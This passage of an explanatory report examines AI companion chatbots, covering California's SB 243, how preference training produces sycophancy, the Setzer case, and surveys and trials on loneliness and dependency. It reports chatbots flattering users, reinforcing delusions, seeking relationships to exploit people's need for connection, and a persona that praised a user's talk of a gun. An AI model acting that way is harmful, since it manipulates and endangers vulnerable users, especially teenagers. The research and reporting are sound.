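Those rules now include California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that the governor approved in October 2025. It requires a company to give clear and conspicuous notice that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial even if no reasonable person would be misled. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. These provisions apply to the company's notices, not to what the character says, so a character could still claim to be human while the company complies with them.

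Researchers disagree about whether it helps to remind people that they're talking to a chatbot. The UBC team thinks reminders within the chat could help, alongside better education about AI. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Such people may confide in it precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them.

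They also think that a reminder could make an isolated person feel worse. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo pointed to a young person who died by suicide after writing in a final message that they wanted to join the chatbot in its reality. If Setzer believed something similar, a notice that Daenerys was not human would not have changed that belief and might have reminded him how far away she was.

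The paper presents an argument, not trial results, and calls for research into how best to word and deliver reminders. It predicts that the risk will depend on what the user is talking about, with less danger in a light conversation than when someone is seeking comfort. SB 243 bases its minimum reminder frequency for minors on elapsed time, so a reminder could arrive during either kind of conversation.

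## Mirroring, romantic role-play and emotional dependency

Segall also objects to what companion chatbots say to users, which doesn't change when users are told that the character is artificial. In her account, the chatbots agree with people, praise them and go along with almost any role-play scene, and people come to rely on this.

### Why chatbots agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and praise the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise even if a company is not trying to keep people talking. Developers commonly refine a model by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which they prefer. They use the answers to train a reward model that estimates how much people will like a reply, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well.

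Training a chatbot on people's choices between replies can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose that 55% of the time, people prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that challenges them. A standard reward model would then score the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time, even though people chose the challenging reply in 45% of the comparisons.

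People also usually make these choices after brief, isolated exchanges, whereas a companion's user may talk to it for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute suggest that models may therefore learn to exploit people's need for connection. They had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much each sought a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

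Role-play adds to the effect, because the user has written much of the story that the model is continuing.

Both influences probably affected Segall's school-bully test on Character.AI, where the persona first discouraged her talk of a gun and then praised it. She recounted the test on Mostly Human without giving the messages in between, so it is hard to say why the persona changed. It may have been going along with her, or goading her as a bully in a story might. Either would be dangerous for a teenager who meant it, and a safety test that sent only her first message would have missed the change.

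### Filter bubbles and friction

Segall fears that chatbots will narrow people's view of the world more than social media did. A social media feed shows people posts they are likely to agree with, but other people write those posts. A chatbot can write whatever the user wants to hear, so, she told Harris, "we're only going to see versions of ourself".

Harris described people whose delusions had grown because a chatbot kept agreeing with them. Some adults, even ones with doctorates in physics, became convinced that they had solved climate change. Others had studied mathematics only through high school, and a chatbot told them they had invented a new theory of prime numbers. He didn't name any of them or estimate how many there are.

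Segall describes the narrowing as a worry that keeps her up at night, not as a finding. It seems most likely in someone who discusses every opinion with one agreeable companion. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can set out the opposing case when a user asks for it, but the people who most need to hear it may be the least likely to ask.

She also infers that people who get used to relationships without friction will cope badly with rejection. Her evening at the dating café gave her a small example. One companion kept flirting after she said it was too soon to call her "baby", but later agreed without complaint to keep things "cool and respectful", where a person might have been embarrassed or argued. Pataranutaporn has a similar worry about constant praise, and asked on Mostly Human whether people who get used to it can go back to a society where others disagree with them.

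The married man she met at the café uses his companion partly to practise social situations, so companions could also have the opposite effect. One trial gives this some support. Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group after one week and after two, but not after three. Chatting with a companion therefore didn't reduce people's desire for contact, at least over three weeks. The researchers did not test how participants handled rejection, and they studied adults, whereas Segall is thinking of teenagers in their first relationships.

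### Romance and the edited messages

Segall called the chatbot in the Setzer case highly sexualized. Character.AI replied that Setzer had rewritten some of the persona's messages to make them explicit.

Without this detail, a reader of the logs could blame the model for lines that a 14-year-old typed. But the company was talking only about some of the messages and how explicit they were. Its reply doesn't address the declarations of love, the persona's request that he come home to her, or why an app open to 14-year-olds let them edit a character's lines into a sexual scene. The model also predicts its next line from text that includes any edits, so one explicit edit could lead it to write explicit replies. In that sense, the company's defence supports Segall's point about mirroring.

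Romantic role-play is common on Character.AI. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult US users, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions, but only about 12% of survey respondents described their relationship with a chatbot in romantic terms. Many users apparently act out a romance without thinking of the character as a partner. The donors chose which conversations to share and may have held back the most intimate ones.

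### What surveys can show

The same survey, by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, is one of the main sources of evidence on companionship and well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) announced its publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* that August. In the survey, 11.8% of people chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as friend, companion or romantic partner when describing the relationship in their own words.

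People who named companionship as their main reason for use reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48). The researchers measured well-being by averaging six answers about topics such as mood, loneliness and life satisfaction, and controlled for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use. The link was weaker when they identified companionship from people's own descriptions (−0.32) or from chat histories (−0.27).

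More intense use, on the other hand, went with higher well-being among people who came mainly for something other than companionship (a slope of 0.30), but the slope was about zero (0.30 − 0.31) for those who came mainly for companionship. So heavy use in itself did not go with unhappiness, which fits Segall's own experience of using ChatGPT all the time. The difference between the two groups disappeared when the researchers grouped people by their descriptions instead of their stated main reason, so it may not be reliable.

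None of this shows that companions make people unhappy. Imagine 1,000 people, 200 of them lonely, and a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. If half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use it, 100 of its 180 users, or 56%, will be lonely, compared with 12% of the 820 people who don't use it. A survey would show a strong link between using the chatbot and loneliness, even though using it made no one lonely. This may well be happening on Character.AI, because Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship there. They say their survey cannot establish cause.

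In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end, and those who did at the end spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The effects were tiny. A one-standard-deviation rise in intensity went with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people, and each standard deviation more of that time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a fall in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations.

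Their title states that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but how intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same final survey, so the results would look much the same if people had become unhappy for some other reason, then withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot. Almost 63% of the original group had dropped out by then, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them.

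*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, published in *Psychological Science*. The results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may then make them lonelier.

### What the trials found

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, including Pataranutaporn, ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 people, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Because the assignment was random, lonely people couldn't all choose the same group.

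People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), more emotionally dependent on it (0.10) and less sociable (−0.05). Participants chose how long to talk, so these figures, like survey results, can't establish that chatbot use caused the changes, though people often cite them as though they came from the randomized part of the trial. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The randomized part supports Segall less. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice became less dependent than those who typed. However, they talked for about six minutes a day instead of four, and the advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users.

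The trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is a better test of whether design causes attachment. The researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings or expressing personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted that pattern as the model ran to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one version every weekday for four weeks.

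On scales of 0 to 100, the warmer versions made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended than the colder ones did. They also increased people's reliance on the chatbot by 2.7 points and their feeling that it understood them by 10.3. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

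This is the best support for Segall's claim that human-like behaviour breeds attachment, because the people who got a warm chatbot had not chosen one. It also matches part of Pataranutaporn's addiction cycle, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. But he also expects them to want ever more extreme versions, and these participants preferred a moderately warm chatbot to the warmest one. The effects also fell well short of a reliance that crowds out other people. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. Discussing emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points.

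Guingrich and Graziano expected their companion to be no more habit-forming than the word games, and checked four weeks after the trial. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a later paper that summarizes the result, the word games were more habit-forming. This was a demanding comparison, because the games included Wordle, which offers a new puzzle every day. Still, most adults evidently don't get hooked on a companion app in three weeks. The trial also weakens the idea that loneliness makes people see a chatbot as human. People who wanted company at the start tended to see it as more human, but people who scored as lonely did not. The more human people thought the chatbot was, the better they said it had been for their relationships.

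### Relief and contentment

Companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people's loneliness was about 7.6 points lower after a chat than before it, from a starting average of 36.6. They had underestimated how much the chat would help. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because a daily check-in made people feel cared for.

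The relief may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) described a trial in which 296 first-term students each spent two weeks either texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This is compatible with the earlier result, because that experiment measured how people felt just after a chat. Pataranutaporn compared AI companionship to junk food, which stops hunger without necessarily nourishing anyone.

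Many people in such relationships say that they are happy. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They analysed 1,506 of its most popular posts. (The figure of 27,000 that came up on Segall's show is the number of members.) A language model classified the posts, with these results:

| What the post described | Share |
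|---|---|
| Becoming attached unintentionally, while using AI for something else | 10.2% |
| Deliberately seeking an AI companion | 6.5% |
| A clear net benefit to the person's life | 25.4% |
| Net harm | 3.0% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Emotional dependency | 9.5% |
| Losing touch with reality | 4.6% |
| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |

Segall highlighted the accidental attachments, which suggest that people can become attached to a product they started using for work. ChatGPT came up far more often than Replika or Character.AI. But most posts fell into neither of the first two rows, so nobody can conclude that only a tenth of members, or most of them, became attached by accident.

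The forum can't show how often companionship goes well, either. Its members want support, their votes decide which posts become popular, and people who were distressed when they gave up an AI partner have little reason to stay. There was also only moderate agreement between the first language model's classifications and a second model's. The posts are more useful for showing how a companion might help. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting because she was always looking for signs of hostility. Talking to her companion gave her a rest from that and energy for her human friends. For her, a relationship without friction seems to make human relationships easier, the reverse of what Segall fears.

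### When the company ends the relationship

People who depend on a companion also depend on the company that runs it. Users grieved when Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. About 17% of the Reddit forum posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed concerned coping with model updates and loss. One member called the week without GPT-4o "crushing". The posts date from August 2025 or earlier, so they cover OpenAI's brief withdrawal of the model but not its retirement in 2026, when users could no longer expect to get it back. Smaller losses can hurt too. Another member lost most of a long conversation to a glitch and wrote that the companion had no memory left.

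In the steering trial, people who had not sought a companion showed a mild form of this. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Grief is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't prove the attachment was harmful, since people also grieve for friends and pets who were good for them.

In late 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18, after first reducing the time they could spend on it. Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, criticized how the company handled teenagers who were already attached to its chatbots. He told Segall that three things affect how people react when a chatbot relationship ends: how human the chatbot seems to them, how final the ending feels, and whether they think the change came from the company or the chatbot itself. He suggested that the app encourage people to tell another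 person what they have been telling the chatbot.

That would at least address the isolation that worries Segall, but a gradual ending also gives teenagers more time with a product the company has decided they should not have. Setzer's case gives reason to fear both a gradual and an abrupt ending, because he used the product for months and his mother believes he grieved once he was cut off.
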